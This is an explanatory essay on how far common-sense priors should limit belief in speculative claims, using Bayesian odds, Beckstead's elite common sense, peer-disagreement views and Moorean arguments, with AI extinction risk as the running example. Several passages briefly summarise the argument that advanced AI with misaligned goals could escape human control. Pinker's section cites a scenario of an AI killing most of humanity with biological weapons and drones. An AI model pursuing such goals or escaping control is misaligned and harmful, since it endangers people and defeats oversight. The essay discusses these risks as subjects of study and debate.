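# Common sense as a prior: how far everyday judgment should constrain belief in far-future and speculative claims

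## Priors, common sense and claims that cannot yet be checked

Common sense as a prior is the idea that a person judging an unusual claim should start from what ordinary or trustworthy people would think of it, and depart from that view only as far as the evidence requires. It matters most for conclusions that nearly everyone finds far-fetched at first, such as that humanity may not survive this century or that the far future matters more than the present. People who accept such conclusions usually reached them by argument. Many who reject them cannot say which step of the argument is wrong, and the debate is about how much their disbelief should count.

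In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes taking seriously an argument that did not feel real to him. In 2013, a man from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, told him about the risk that artificial intelligence might destroy humanity. Carlsmith laughed and asked whether he meant something like the film *I, Robot*, but the man didn't laugh. Carlsmith read up on the argument and, although he had questions about it, thought it strong enough to take seriously. He could picture the charred cities and starvation of a nuclear war, but when he tried to picture an AI catastrophe he got only as far as nanobots, which he couldn't picture well. Many others he met who worked on the subject were also convinced by the argument but still instinctively expected normal life to continue.

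The argument that AI endangers humanity runs as follows: people will build machines more capable than themselves, the machines will act on long-term goals, nobody can be sure of giving them the right goals, and a species that is no longer the most capable may lose control of what happens next. According to *The basic case for doom*, the steps are few and "none of them are obviously wrong". Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out much the same case in order to list the holes in it. A careful reader might nevertheless find no mistake in any step and still not believe that humanity is in danger. The question is then whether that disbelief is evidence against the conclusion or merely prejudice.

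Carlsmith at first took his unmoved gut as a sign that he should perhaps be more sceptical. He has since come to give it less weight, because gut reactions cope badly with a future very unlike the present. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* bases its doubt on the warnings of nuclear war, nuclear winter and climate catastrophe that its columnist has lived through. In September 2026 the columnist found some of the AI scenarios "scarily plausible" but was still not convinced. Those earlier warnings provide a rough track record, which is a different kind of evidence from a failure to imagine nanobots. Working out how much either should count takes a little probability theory.

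### Bayes' rule in odds form

The *prior* is the probability that a person gives to a claim before taking some piece of evidence into account, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The evidence comes in through its *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way and should change nobody's mind. Bayes' rule connects the three, and it is easiest to use with odds in place of probabilities (a probability of 1 in 10 is odds of 1 to 9, one chance for and nine against):

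posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose several people read the same argument and agree that it is fairly strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 20. They differ only in their priors.

| Prior | Prior odds | Odds after multiplying by 20 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 20 to 999 | about 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 20 to 99 | about 17% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 20 to 9 | about 69% |

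All of them have reasoned correctly. To reach 69% as well, the first reader would need evidence with a ratio of about 2,220, which is 111 times as strong. So when people who know the same arguments disagree widely about the danger, the difference may come largely from their priors.

Bayes' rule doesn't determine which prior to start from. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2005, called this its main problem, because even if each later prior is the previous posterior, there must have been a first prior. The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in the comments that the likelihood deserves more worry than the prior, because the prior enters the calculation once and the likelihood enters again with every data point. He has a point about ordinary statistics, where enough data will bring two people who start far apart close together, provided that neither started at exactly 0 or 1.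 For human extinction, there are only some arguments and indirect observations, too few to make the choice of prior unimportant.

Anyone who gives a claim a very low prior must also think it unlikely that their probability will ever rise very far. A consistent reasoner's probability today is the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Carlsmith points out that nobody should therefore think it more than 50% likely that their probability will one day double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 must be at least 99% sure of never reaching 1 in 10. Some people who call a catastrophe absurd would accept that, but others may find that their real prior was higher than they had said.

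People also disagree, separately from their priors, about how strong an argument is as evidence. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023), a forecaster who took the risk seriously but distrusted the highest estimates, worried that a small, intelligent community had spent a great deal of time producing arguments for the danger, while no community had put as much effort into finding arguments against it. If so, a reader would probably encounter a persuasive case whether or not the danger was real. As an illustration, if the chance of encountering one is 90% when the danger is real and 60% when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, though the reader may have felt it to be 20. A prior of 10% then rises to about 14%.

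Sempere also separates the probability an argument implies from the probability a person should hold all things considered. His example is the old case for taxing land, which holds that a tax on land value cannot distort anyone's decisions because the supply of land is fixed. This seems completely sound until someone has to measure the value. A reader who finds no error in an argument has learned only that any error is hard to find. If an argument implies a 50% chance of catastrophe, and the reader gives the argument a 40% chance of being roughly right and would otherwise put the risk at 1%, the overall probability is about 21%. Sempere's own estimate for an AI catastrophe was around 10%, so he did not dismiss the risk.

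A disagreement of this second kind arose in the comments under *Common sense as a prior* (2013), the essay in which the philosopher Nick Beckstead put forward the idea in its current form. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that AI could destroy humanity, wrote that he would happily grant common sense a prior of 40% for the claim that quantum mechanics describes a single world, and then go below 1% after considering the arguments. A change that large requires evidence more than 66 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. Another commenter, who did not dispute the 40%, asked how the arguments could be worth so much when great physicists had thought about the question for nearly a century without reaching a consensus for many worlds.

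A person's disbelief is evidence against a claim to the extent that false claims strike them as absurd more often than true ones do. If every unprecedented claim strikes them as absurd, the reaction has a likelihood ratio of 1 for such claims and carries no information. Someone who starts from a low prior because a claim sounds absurd has already counted the absurdity, and would be counting it twice if they also used it to discount the argument.

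### Stakes, and claims nobody can check yet

Someone who gives a catastrophe a posterior probability of 2% disbelieves in it, in the ordinary sense of the word, but may still have reason to worry about it. That depends on *expected value*, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. About eight billion people are alive, so a 2% chance of killing them all amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Even the prior of 1 in 1,000, before considering any argument, gives eight million.

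An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, found the phrase he took for his title grimly funny and asked what could be similarly bad. One answer, which fits the second half of the definition, is a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. It would leave people alive but close off most of what they might have become.

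Benthall also gives a formula that helps separate disputes about fact from disputes about value. He writes that risk is hazard (the probability of the harmful event) times exposure (the value of what it threatens) times vulnerability (how susceptible that thing is to the harm). Hazard and vulnerability are matters of fact, but exposure is partly a matter of value because someone has to decide what to count. One person might count only people now alive, while another counts every life that would otherwise be lived before the sun burns out. The second person is close to *longtermism*, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority (in its strong version, the most important one). The two could agree exactly on the probability of the event and still disagree entirely about what to do.

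Both the factual claim and the moral one conflict with common sense, but the conflict may not deserve the same weight in each case. Evidence can raise or lower the probability of a forecast such as "Humanity will probably survive the century." It is much harder to think of an observation that would be more likely if future people mattered as much as present ones than if they did not.

Forecasts of extinction are *speculative claims*, meaning that they rest mainly on argument and nobody can yet check them by observation or against a track record. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, thinks this undermines the numbers people attach to them. In his Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), he calls forecasts of extinction by AI "prophecies" that all depend on critical assumptions nobody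 can test. He reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance at better than 10% within a decade, while his own answer is a flat no. But that answer is also speculative. When Vermeer and his colleagues studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and the deliberate alteration of the climate as ways AI might end humanity, they found large obstacles to each but still wrote that such threats "cannot be ruled out".

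Declining to give a number does not avoid the problem either. Beckstead observes that people who say they are suspending judgment about the long-term effects of their actions often act as if those effects were very close to zero, which is a strong and precise belief.

### Three things called common sense

Both sides of the debate over AI danger appeal to common sense. In the autumn of 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker over his scepticism about that danger. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander argued that it is "common-sensically" true that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, an earlier model in the same OpenAI series, and that if the series continues, some later model will surpass humans. He added that he would like to read Pinker's own words to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. Pinker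 (2026) used that phrase as the first heading of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* Under it he quoted a scenario, co-written by Alexander, in which an AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons in 2030 and sends drones after the survivors. He also reported that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Each man plainly finds the other's position hard to believe, so incredulity alone cannot settle which of them has common sense on his side.

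Part of the difficulty is that "common sense" has several meanings. In *Why Common Sense Matters*, van Woudenberg and Peels find that philosophers use the phrase for beliefs, intuitions, principles, a mental faculty and a loose method. Three senses matter here.

The first sense of "common sense" is what most people believe. In this sense, which the ancient Greeks used, it was common sense in ancient Greece that Zeus was the highest of the gods. Such a belief can be false, and it can stop being common sense within a generation.

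Common sense can also mean the way sensible people reason. They assume that things are probably as they seem, don't give up a belief without good reason, and don't add explanations they don't need. Someone who follows these rules with unusual information may reach a conclusion that most people reject, just as a jury that has heard all the evidence may return a verdict that surprises the public. Beckstead's proposal relies mainly on this kind of common sense.

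"Common sense" can also mean the gut reaction that a claim is absurd, which can outlast the belief that goes with it. Van Woudenberg and Peels mention the impression that speeds add up, which persists in people who know from Einstein's special relativity that they strictly do not. Carlsmith's trouble with nanobots is another example. His reasoning had led him to accept something that still felt absurd, so the second and third senses of "common sense" conflicted.

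The idea that reasoning must start from common sense owes much to Thomas Reid (1710–1796), a Scottish philosopher who wrote that philosophy "has no other root but the principles of Common Sense". Bayes' rule does not specify where priors should come from, and Caplan reads Reid as answering that they should come from common sense. Common sense has been wrong, for instance about whether the sun goes round the earth. Caplan replies that only a stronger piece of common sense, such as trust in perception, can overturn a weaker one.

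Reid's principles were very basic, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, their denial is typically absurd as well as false, people cannot live without them, and common sense "constrains, rather than dictates" the positions a philosopher may hold. One such principle is that the people we talk to have minds. The claim that humanity will still be here in 2100 is probably not one, because although most people take it for granted, a person can doubt it without absurdity and still live an ordinary life. Reid's view therefore supports common ways of reasoning more than it supports common forecasts.

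People in this debate disagree about how much authority to give common sense, and in which sense of the term. Beckstead thinks people should start from what a broad group of trustworthy people would conclude, and depart from it only for reasons that group would accept. On the Moorean view, named after the twentieth-century philosopher G. E. Moore, an argument that contradicts a firm common belief deserves distrust even when nobody can identify the faulty premise. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, would consider many arguments but limit how much any one of them can affect a decision. Yudkowsky and other critics of deference hold that people should judge an argument on its merits, regardless of who rejects it.

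## Beckstead: start from what a broad group of trustworthy people would conclude

Beckstead published *Common sense as a prior* on LessWrong, an online forum for people who want to reason better, where many readers held unusual views. He wanted to work out how people should respond when others hold different opinions and form them in different ways. He mainly recommends imagining a broad coalition of trustworthy people who have all your evidence and are trying to be accurate, and believing what they would believe. He credits many of the ideas to Karnofsky.

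The conclusion to start from may be one the coalition does not yet hold. In the comments, Beckstead discusses investors who choose actively managed funds, although economists strongly support index funds, which track the market. He thinks the most trustworthy of these investors would switch if they knew the case for index funds, and he had persuaded some people to switch. So he would follow how such people reason, even where that conflicts with what they currently do.

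### Starting opinions and ways of updating

Beckstead uses *elite common sense* to mean an impartial combination of the epistemic standards of people who are trustworthy by widely accepted indicators. A person's *epistemic standards* are how they get from evidence to conclusions, rather than the conclusions themselves. He wants elite common sense to serve as a prior in two senses. Someone with no unusual information about a question should start with the opinion that trustworthy people hold. She should then revise that opinion by giving new evidence the weight they would give it.

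Beckstead illustrated revision with a numerical example. Suppose elite common sense gives a claim odds of 1 to 100, and you observe something that seems to you 100 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the two gives even odds. Beckstead allows that calculation only if trustworthy people would agree with your factor of 100. If they would put it at 5, the odds become 5 to 100, a probability of just under 5%. This condition is hard to meet for speculative claims, because people who read the same argument can differ greatly over its strength.

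To apply the framework, you find out what trustworthy people think about the issue, identify the information and analysis you can add, and try to work out what they would make of it. In an example that a commenter offered and Beckstead accepted, you know of a theoretical argument for an economic policy and of nothing against it, but most of these people have never considered the matter. You explain the argument to as representative a sample of them as you can find. Nearly all of them quickly become confident in the policy, so you become confident in it too.

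Usually nobody can run such a poll, so people have to do the last step in their heads, using the same standards Beckstead wants them to set aside. He accepts that everyone must start from their own standards to understand anyone else's. He also warns of the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many people agree with us. He does no calculations with the framework and regards it as mostly conceptual, perhaps useful as one model among several.

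### Who counts as trustworthy

Beckstead's suggested indicators include IQ, success in business or academic life, respected intellectual achievements, and success in any competitive field where people win by predicting well and making good decisions. He isn't much attached to the list, but he insists that the indicators be ones many people would accept, because we tend to be impressed by people who share our own strengths and blind spots. An academic choosing a panel by personal taste might fill it with people who are good at explicit argument and leave out those who judge well but can't explain how. If everyone on the panel errs in the same direction, adding members won't cancel the error. In the comments, he adds that people should choose their indicators in advance and stick with them.

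The broader the group, the harder it is to know what its members think. Beckstead considers the 20 smartest people he has met, whose views he could guess, but they are few and probably share his biases. He could instead take the 10 most-cited people in each of 10 respected disciplines, 100 business leaders and 100 heads of state. That group is broad and trustworthy by public standards, but he would struggle to know what they think. As a rough guideline for his readers, he settles on the top 10% of people with an Ivy League-equivalent education. He thinks the exact choice usually matters little, because most people defer to others more trustworthy than themselves.

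Beckstead's approach gives specialists as much weight as trustworthy people would give them. Trustworthy people generally accept what physicists say about physics and what doctors say about medicine, but they give only partial weight to economists and psychologists, and less to sociologists and philosophers. When a question has no plausible experts, what the broader group would think matters more. Human extinction is arguably such a question, since nobody has a track record of predicting it.

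The framework also needs a way to combine the group's opinions. Beckstead suspects that a plain average gives too much weight to cranks. If 99 algorithms value a stock at its market price and one values it at 100 times that, the average is about double the market price, an estimate he wouldn't believe. *Challenges of Majoritarianism* raises the choice between a linear and a geometric average, which makes a large difference for improbable events. If one person puts a catastrophe at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 1,000, the linear average is about 5% and the geometric average is 1%. Beckstead wasn't calculating anything, so this hadn't troubled him, but anyone who wants a probability of extinction from his framework will have to choose between these averages or find another method.

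### Equal weight and majority opinion

Philosophers had already been arguing about a simpler case, in which you and a friend watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won. You have always considered her as good a judge as you are, but you are confident that it was Horse A and she is equally confident that it was Horse B. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that you should now think the two of you equally likely to be right, which is known as the *equal-weight view*. He thinks that favoring your own judgment would have an absurd result. If you could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements you could conclude that you had been right in about seventy of them and were the better judge, without ever checking a result.

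He also considers an advisor who lacks some of your information. A weather forecaster whose judgment you trust puts the chance of rain at 5%, but she doesn't know that you have been seeding the clouds. You should adopt the probability she would give if she knew. Elga calls this treating her as a *guru* and writes it as

P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X)

where H is the claim, P stands for your probabilities, P′ for hers, and X for the information that only you have. Beckstead's recommendation has nearly the same form, with elite common sense as the guru. Elga thinks such complete deference is rarely reasonable, because if the forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants you would just conclude that she was crazy.

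Beckstead and Elga differ over how to decide whose judgment is as good as yours. One complaint against the equal-weight view is that it would leave people with no convictions, since intelligent people disagree about almost everything interesting. Elga replies with the example of Ann and Beth, friends with opposing politics who disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is also wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion and may keep her own opinion. Beckstead's rules would make this harder for Ann, because she has rated Beth by how far Beth agrees with her. If disagreement on related questions were enough to discount someone's judgment, a person convinced that AI will kill everyone could dismiss every sceptic they thought was wrong about those questions.

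Elga allows incredulity to carry some weight. Suppose you and a friend are splitting a modest restaurant bill, and you calculate a share of $28 while she calculates $280. You may favour your own answer, provided you would have expected beforehand to be right in cases where hers struck you as insane. You lose that advantage if she finds your answer just as insane and each of you has been wrong in about half of such disagreements. Alexander and Pinker are in a similar position over AI, except that they have no past disagreements of this kind that have been settled.

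Beckstead thinks the two-person case can also mislead. He had seen people meet one brilliant advocate of a strange theory and, out of modesty, move a long way towards it. He thinks modesty requires them to stay closer to elite common sense, because what counts is the opinion of trustworthy people in general, most of whom they have never talked to.

*Philosophical majoritarianism* is the view that on most issues the average opinion of humanity is a better guide to the truth than one's own judgment. Hal Finney argues for it in *Philosophical Majoritarianism* by picturing opinions as a bell curve with the truth somewhere off the peak. People do better by trusting themselves only if they are closer to the truth than the peak is, and those people always make up less than half of the population. On a normal curve, if the average opinion is off by a tenth of a standard deviation, about 8% of people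 are better off ignoring it. The figure rises to 34% at half a standard deviation and 48% at a whole one. So deferring works best where opinions vary widely and people's biases mostly cancel out. Finney treats the majority view as a default that a person may reject for very strong reasons, and his conclusion depends partly on how overconfident people tend to be about their own opinions.

Beckstead departs from Finney by relying on an elite, and by caring more about how its members reason than about what they currently believe. A person may therefore disagree with nearly everyone, the elite included, if she has evidence they lack and good reason to think it would convince them. Unlike many philosophers, he also offers his view as a set of rough guidelines with possible exceptions. That may have been prudent, because the broader position that peers should move towards each other when they disagree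 has since been heavily criticised. Justin, who defends it in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, reports that someone has already written its "obituary".

### The reasons for deferring

Beckstead offers a collection of arguments he calls weak. Several come from areas where people soon find out whether they were right, so they may be even weaker for claims about extinction or the far future.

The best empirical support comes from forecasting. A 1989 review by Clemen found that combining several forecasts substantially improves accuracy. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, got its lowest errors by averaging people's probabilities and then moving the result further from 50%. Beckstead admits that he hadn't read the studies closely, but they are strong evidence about questions whose answers are later known. Averaging also helps with other questions, because it cancels errors that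 point in different directions, but it doesn't correct an error that everyone shares. If the true risk of some catastrophe were 10% and three people guessed 0%, 1% and 2%, their average of 1% would be no better than the middle guess. Without outcomes to check, nobody can tell whether a group shares an error like this, or how far to move its average from 50%.

Condorcet's jury theorem has a similar limit. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each person has only a 40% chance. Beckstead grants that the theorem's assumptions are far from true. The independence assumption conflicts with his own observation that many people copy their opinions from the most trustworthy. An article on the *metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy* raises a further doubt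 about moral questions, such as how much future people matter. If there are moral facts, the average voter may not be more than 50% likely to get them right.

Another argument is that people owe almost everything they know to others. Beckstead writes that a small group of very intelligent humans cut off from all culture would have little advantage over other animals, and he sees reliance on elite common sense as part of the same process that made humans so successful. Cultures also keep practices that work for reasons nobody understands. In Java, villagers treated children with night blindness by dripping the juice of lightly roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. Visiting researchers couldn't see how this would help until they noticed that the villagers then fed the child the rest of the liver, which is rich in vitamin A, though the villagers didn't count the feeding as part of the treatment.

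Beckstead uses this story to argue for giving somewhat more weight to people's conclusions than to their stated reasons. He also thinks bedtime prayer is reasonable for Christians, but not for the reasons they might give. For example, it gives them a chance to reflect on the day's mistakes. The liver remedy shows that a practice can be sound even when its explanation is wrong, but it probably lasted because families saw children recover over many generations. Nobody has been able to test beliefs about extinction in that way, so the argument from inherited practices gives little support to the common expectation that humanity will survive.

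He also appeals to a marketplace of ideas, in which people suffer for foolish beliefs and benefit from sensible ones. For beliefs that don't affect anyone's decisions, the only consequences are social. He likens his framework to PageRank, Google's method of ranking a web page by how many highly ranked pages link to it, though the comparison mostly illustrates what he means. He also looked at three questions on the website Quora to check his prediction that he would prefer the elite answer to his own. He did each time, though in one case only weakly. This is hardly a test, since there were only three questions and he judged the answers himself.

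The argument that carries over best is that people usually have no grounds for favouring their own epistemic standards over everyone else's. It doesn't depend on feedback and, if anything, is stronger without it, because a person with no results to point to has a harder time showing that she is the better judge. But the argument gives her no reason to prefer an elite to the general public, and it no longer applies if she has independent evidence that she has thought about the question more carefully than most.

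For some questions she might, because people don't always try to be accurate. Beckstead thinks they try hard when it serves their present interests, as in their jobs and families, and much less hard in politics, religion and philosophy, or when the rewards are very far off. In the comments, Carl Shulman pointed out that this seemed to make the framework least applicable to charity and long-run policy, where Beckstead mainly used it. Beckstead agreed that this counted against him, but replied that people's present interests include their concern for others and for humanity's future, and that GiveWell had won wide support by thinking carefully about how to do good. He was less sure about speculation on the very long run.

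### Convincing people and beating them in argument

Because the third step is hard to carry out in imagination, Beckstead recommends testing an unconventional view by trying to convince a broad range of capable people, using only rational means. The result is often good evidence of whether their standards support the view. He does not think common biases are much of an obstacle. For example, people readily admit to scope insensitivity, the failure to care more about a problem when it affects many more people.

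Beckstead distinguishes convincing someone from beating them in an argument. If the world's smartest creationist debated an ordinary high-school student who accepts evolution, the student would lose badly, but Beckstead thinks the student should hardly change his mind. The student knows that people on either side could beat him, so his inability to answer is very weak evidence against evolution. The views of the most trustworthy people are much better evidence about whether evolution is true. Someone who keeps winning arguments for a strange conclusion but convinces almost nobody may be in the creationist's position.

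Beckstead quotes a different view from Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund that was the world's largest in 2011. Dalio sought out the smartest people he could find to challenge his opinions, and cared only about their reasoning, not their conclusions. Beckstead suspects that the reasoning matters more when the people on both sides are formidable.

The test also depends on people being willing to listen. One commenter described respected people who "mostly just giggle" at a claim and won't discuss it. Beckstead suggested several possible explanations, some of which have nothing to do with whether the claim is true. These people might not care about the outcomes at stake, see any decision that depends on the answer, or expect more thought to change their minds. Nobody may have presented the case to them well, or talk about the distant future may be mostly a way of showing which side one is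 on.

Suppose that a careful audience rejects 90% of false claims and 30% of true ones. Its rejection is then three times as probable if the claim is false, a likelihood ratio of 3, which is a good reason to lower one's confidence. If an audience laughs at 95% of false claims and 90% of true ones, the ratio is about 1.06, and its laughter is almost no evidence against the claim. A favourable reaction can also mislead. The people in the example about economic policy heard only the argument in favour, so Sempere's worry about one-sided production of arguments applies to them too.

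When someone complains that elite common sense is unreliable, Beckstead asks how reliable it is "compared to me?" If the financial crisis of 2008 showed that people are bad at pricing derivatives, that gives me no reason to trust my own prices unless I'm less prone to the mistake. He had often heard people defend confident, unusual views on philosophy or taxation by saying that most people are bad at thinking about the subject, but they rarely explained why they were exceptions. A better argument would be that economists understand farm subsidies better than most people do, that trustworthy people would agree if they saw the evidence, and that I know what economists think. Someone who has studied existential risk for years can claim to have more information than the public, but Beckstead thinks she must also give reasons outsiders would accept for believing she has interpreted it well.

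### Three objections

Beckstead's main reply to the objection that elite common sense is often wrong is to agree, and to claim only that it is more reliable than the private standards of the vast majority of individuals. Similarly, showing that markets often misprice assets doesn't show that you can beat the market. A commenter asked whether people who followed the framework would have passed the American constitutional amendments that barred denying the vote on grounds of race or sex. Beckstead thought that trustworthy people tend to join good movements earlier than the general public, so wider use of his approach might have sped up progress, but he admitted that he hadn't studied the history. Another commenter suspected that he was using hindsight to decide who had been trustworthy.

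The second objection is that the most successful people are often highly unconventional. Beckstead suspects, but can't prove, that they mostly depart from elite common sense in ways that trustworthy people would endorse if they had the same information. He also compares them to the gamblers who won the most, who probably used the riskiest strategies, as did the gamblers who lost the most. We hear less about the people who defied convention and became cranks. This is a good reason not to copy the winners' methods, but it doesn't show that any particular unconventional belief is false.

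Beckstead does see a benefit in thinking independently, because it builds good habits. He recommends keeping track of both your own impressions and what elite common sense would make of your evidence, and using elite common sense to guide decisions where the two conflict. Finney (2008), in *Naming beliefs*, notes that there was no good term for the belief a person would hold if she ignored everyone else's disagreement, and thinks this belief may be more useful for others to know than the one she holds after considering that disagreement. If members of a group report only the opinions they reached after deferring, the group may count the same opinion many times.

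Religion is the hardest case for Beckstead. Most people in the world believe in some kind of higher power, and intelligent believers are hard to argue out of it, so deferring to common sense would seem to require belief in God. Beckstead says his framework does not recommend that belief. His first reason is that the most trustworthy people are much more likely than the general public to be atheists. He cites a 1998 survey of the US National Academy of Sciences in which only 7% of respondents said they believed in God.

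Yudkowsky asked who had decided that scientists were the elite on this question, since a person in the street might name theologians or the Catholic Church. Beckstead answered that graduates of top universities would give scientists' opinion a reasonable amount of weight, but conceded that they would not rely on scientists alone. He gave no figures for the graduates, or for the business leaders and heads of state who also meet his standards. Even if the elite are more likely than the public to be atheists, most of them may not be, as would be the case if the shares were 25% and 5%.

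Beckstead also observes that believers disagree about what God is, and that more religious people become atheists than the reverse. The disagreement counts against any particular creed, but it is weaker evidence against a higher power of some kind. If 90 people in a hundred are religious and one in ten of each group changes sides, nine people will leave religion and one will join it, even though neither side is more persuasive. Beckstead would have to compare rates of conversion, and allow for the social pressures he mentions, before he could infer much from the conversions.

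Beckstead's reason with the most serious consequences for the rest of his framework is that people don't try hard to be accurate about religion and have little patience for long discussions of it. He thinks this lets someone who has thought unusually carefully rely more on her own judgment, and he finds atheism more common among people who try very hard to be accurate. That may be right, but a person worried about AI could say the same about the respected people who laugh at her. If an atheist doesn't have to convince believers because they haven't thought carefully about religion, then the person worried about AI shouldn't have to convince the people who laugh at her.

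Beckstead adds that when people won't think carefully about a subject, this is a sign that careful thought about it isn't very useful, and that the framework therefore fails mostly on subjects where failure matters little. This inference is especially doubtful for existential risk, because Beckstead himself expects people to neglect accuracy when the rewards are distant. They might ignore a danger to later generations even if thinking about it were very useful.

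Beckstead admits that his points about religion feel "uncomfortably close to lousy contrarian excuses". He concludes that most believers should be substantially less confident, that atheists who haven't tried hard to be right should be modest, and that only people who show strong signs of having thought carefully may be fairly sure that God doesn't exist. He would have liked a clear, principled way for the framework to support atheism more strongly. Without one, the religious case suggests that a thoughtful person can usually find reasons to exempt her surest beliefs from the framework.

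### What he concedes and what he recommends

Beckstead thinks his framework is weak under two conditions. One is unwillingness to consider arguments carefully. The other is when defying elite common sense could bring a large benefit with little downside, and you will find out reasonably soon whether you were right. Many odd business ideas and scientific hypotheses meet this second condition. He thinks it can make sense to bet on a few of them without convincing anyone first, though a really good idea should persuade a fair number of capable people that it is at least worth trying. For example, people could think Facebook was worth starting without being confident it would succeed. This exception gives little help to someone with a theory about the far future, who may never find out whether it was right.

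Another commenter asked where the framework would lead people away from the views of effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Beckstead listed several differences without defending them in detail. He would be more sceptical of most philosophical arguments, including those that depend on an idiosyncratic moral outlook, and of strategies for doing good that seem weird to most people. He would move cost-effectiveness estimates closer to common sense and show more respect for the causes that leading foundations support. He also wanted people with unusual views to be more open about their thinking and to test those views on others. These were all starting points that further evidence could change.

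He applied the same caution to his own circle, which included LessWrong and the effective altruists. He thought trustworthy people would take these groups more seriously if they knew more about them, but not seriously enough to justify high confidence in many of the groups' more unusual views. He advised great caution about estimates of expected value that rest on a tiny probability of an enormous payoff, differ greatly from elite common sense and don't persuade trustworthy people. He accepted that speculative work on the very long run might never reach conclusions that a broad coalition would support, and that this would count against doing it, but he hoped to find some areas where credible work was possible.

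## The Moorean view: distrust arguments that contradict firm common beliefs

In Beckstead's example, a high-school student who loses a debate with a brilliant creationist can reasonably keep believing in evolution because better-informed people accept it. On the Moorean view, people can also reasonably keep a belief without relying on others' opinions, as long as they are more certain of it than of the premises of the argument against it. The view began as a reply to sceptics who argue that nobody can know whether anything exists outside their own mind.

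### Two hands and a pencil

In *Proof of an External World* (1962), the text of a 1939 lecture, G. E. Moore answered the sceptics by holding up his hands, saying "Here is one hand" and "and here is another", and concluding that two human hands existed. He thought a proof needs a premise that the speaker knows to be true, that differs from the conclusion, and that entails it. He said his proof met these conditions, as does proving that a page contains three misprints by pointing to them. He could not prove that he was holding up his hands, because he would first have had to prove that he wasn't dreaming, but he held that people can know things they can't prove.

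Many philosophers have complained that this begs the question. Doulas argues in *Moore's Fourth Condition* that Moore had worried about the problem since the late 1920s. Moore thought that a proof begs the question in an important sense when a person doesn't know its premises independently of its conclusion, but this stricter test does not appear in the published lecture.

Moore's later defenders rely more on a comparison he made elsewhere. Bertrand Russell held that nobody knows for certain that the object in front of them is a pencil, or that another person is conscious. Moore found four assumptions behind this view and agreed with three of them. Yet he was more certain that he knew he was looking at a pencil than of any of the four. He ended by asking how anyone could decide whether it is rational to be more certain of that knowledge or of the assumptions.

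William Lycan, in *Moore Against the New Skeptics* (2001), thinks a deductive argument can only offer a comparison between the plausibility of its premises and the plausibility of denying its conclusion. A valid argument shows only that nobody can consistently accept its premises and reject its conclusion. Suppose a philosopher argues that time is unreal. If time is unreal, Lycan did not have breakfast before lunch, but he remembers doing so and always does. He is far more certain of this than of any abstract premise about past and future, so he concludes that at least one of the premises is false. He grants that identifying the false premise would be more illuminating, but thinks the argument fails even if he can't.

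### What the doubts must add up to

Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Common Sense as Evidence*, defends the same principle: the more credible the belief that an argument contradicts, the less credible it is that the argument is sound. Probability theory shows what this commits a person to. Suppose that five premises jointly entail a conclusion, and you still give the conclusion a probability of 1% after considering them. If the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false too. You must therefore think it at least 99% likely that one or more of them is false. The chance that at least one of several things is the case can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so

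doubt about premise 1 + … + doubt about premise 5 ≥ 99%

and your doubts must average about 20% or more.

If a valid argument has five premises and you find its conclusion only 1% likely, your doubts about the premises must add up to at least 99%, or about 20% each on average. That average is enough only if no two premises could be false together. If the premises are independent and you doubt them equally, you must doubt each by about 60%, because five premises with a 40% chance each have only about a 1% chance of all being true. A reader who finds each of the five premises 95% likely has doubts that add up to 25%, so she should give the conclusion at least 75%, and it is inconsistent for her to give it 1%. With 20 premises, an average doubt of 5% can be enough to make the conclusion that unlikely.

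Coherence requires her to change something, but she could lower her confidence in the premises, raise her confidence in the conclusion, or do some of both. To get a definite answer, she needs a further assumption. Suppose that she judged the premises independent and gave each of them 95%, that she judged the conclusion separately, and that only then did she learn that the premises entail it. This rules out one combination, in which every premise is true and the conclusion is false. If she removes that combination and keeps the relative odds of all the others, she gets these results:

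| Conclusion, before | Conclusion, after | All five premises true, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | about 4 in a million | about 3 in a million |
| 1% | about 4% | about 3% |
| 10% | about 33% | about 25% |
| 50% | about 82% | about 63% |

Before she saw the connection, she thought it 77% likely that all five premises were true. If she had given the conclusion a one-in-a-million chance, she should now be nearly certain that the argument is unsound. If she had given it 50%, she should mostly accept the argument. But the calculation is the same whether she had good reasons for her starting probability or had never taken the conclusion seriously.

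### Knowledge and prejudice

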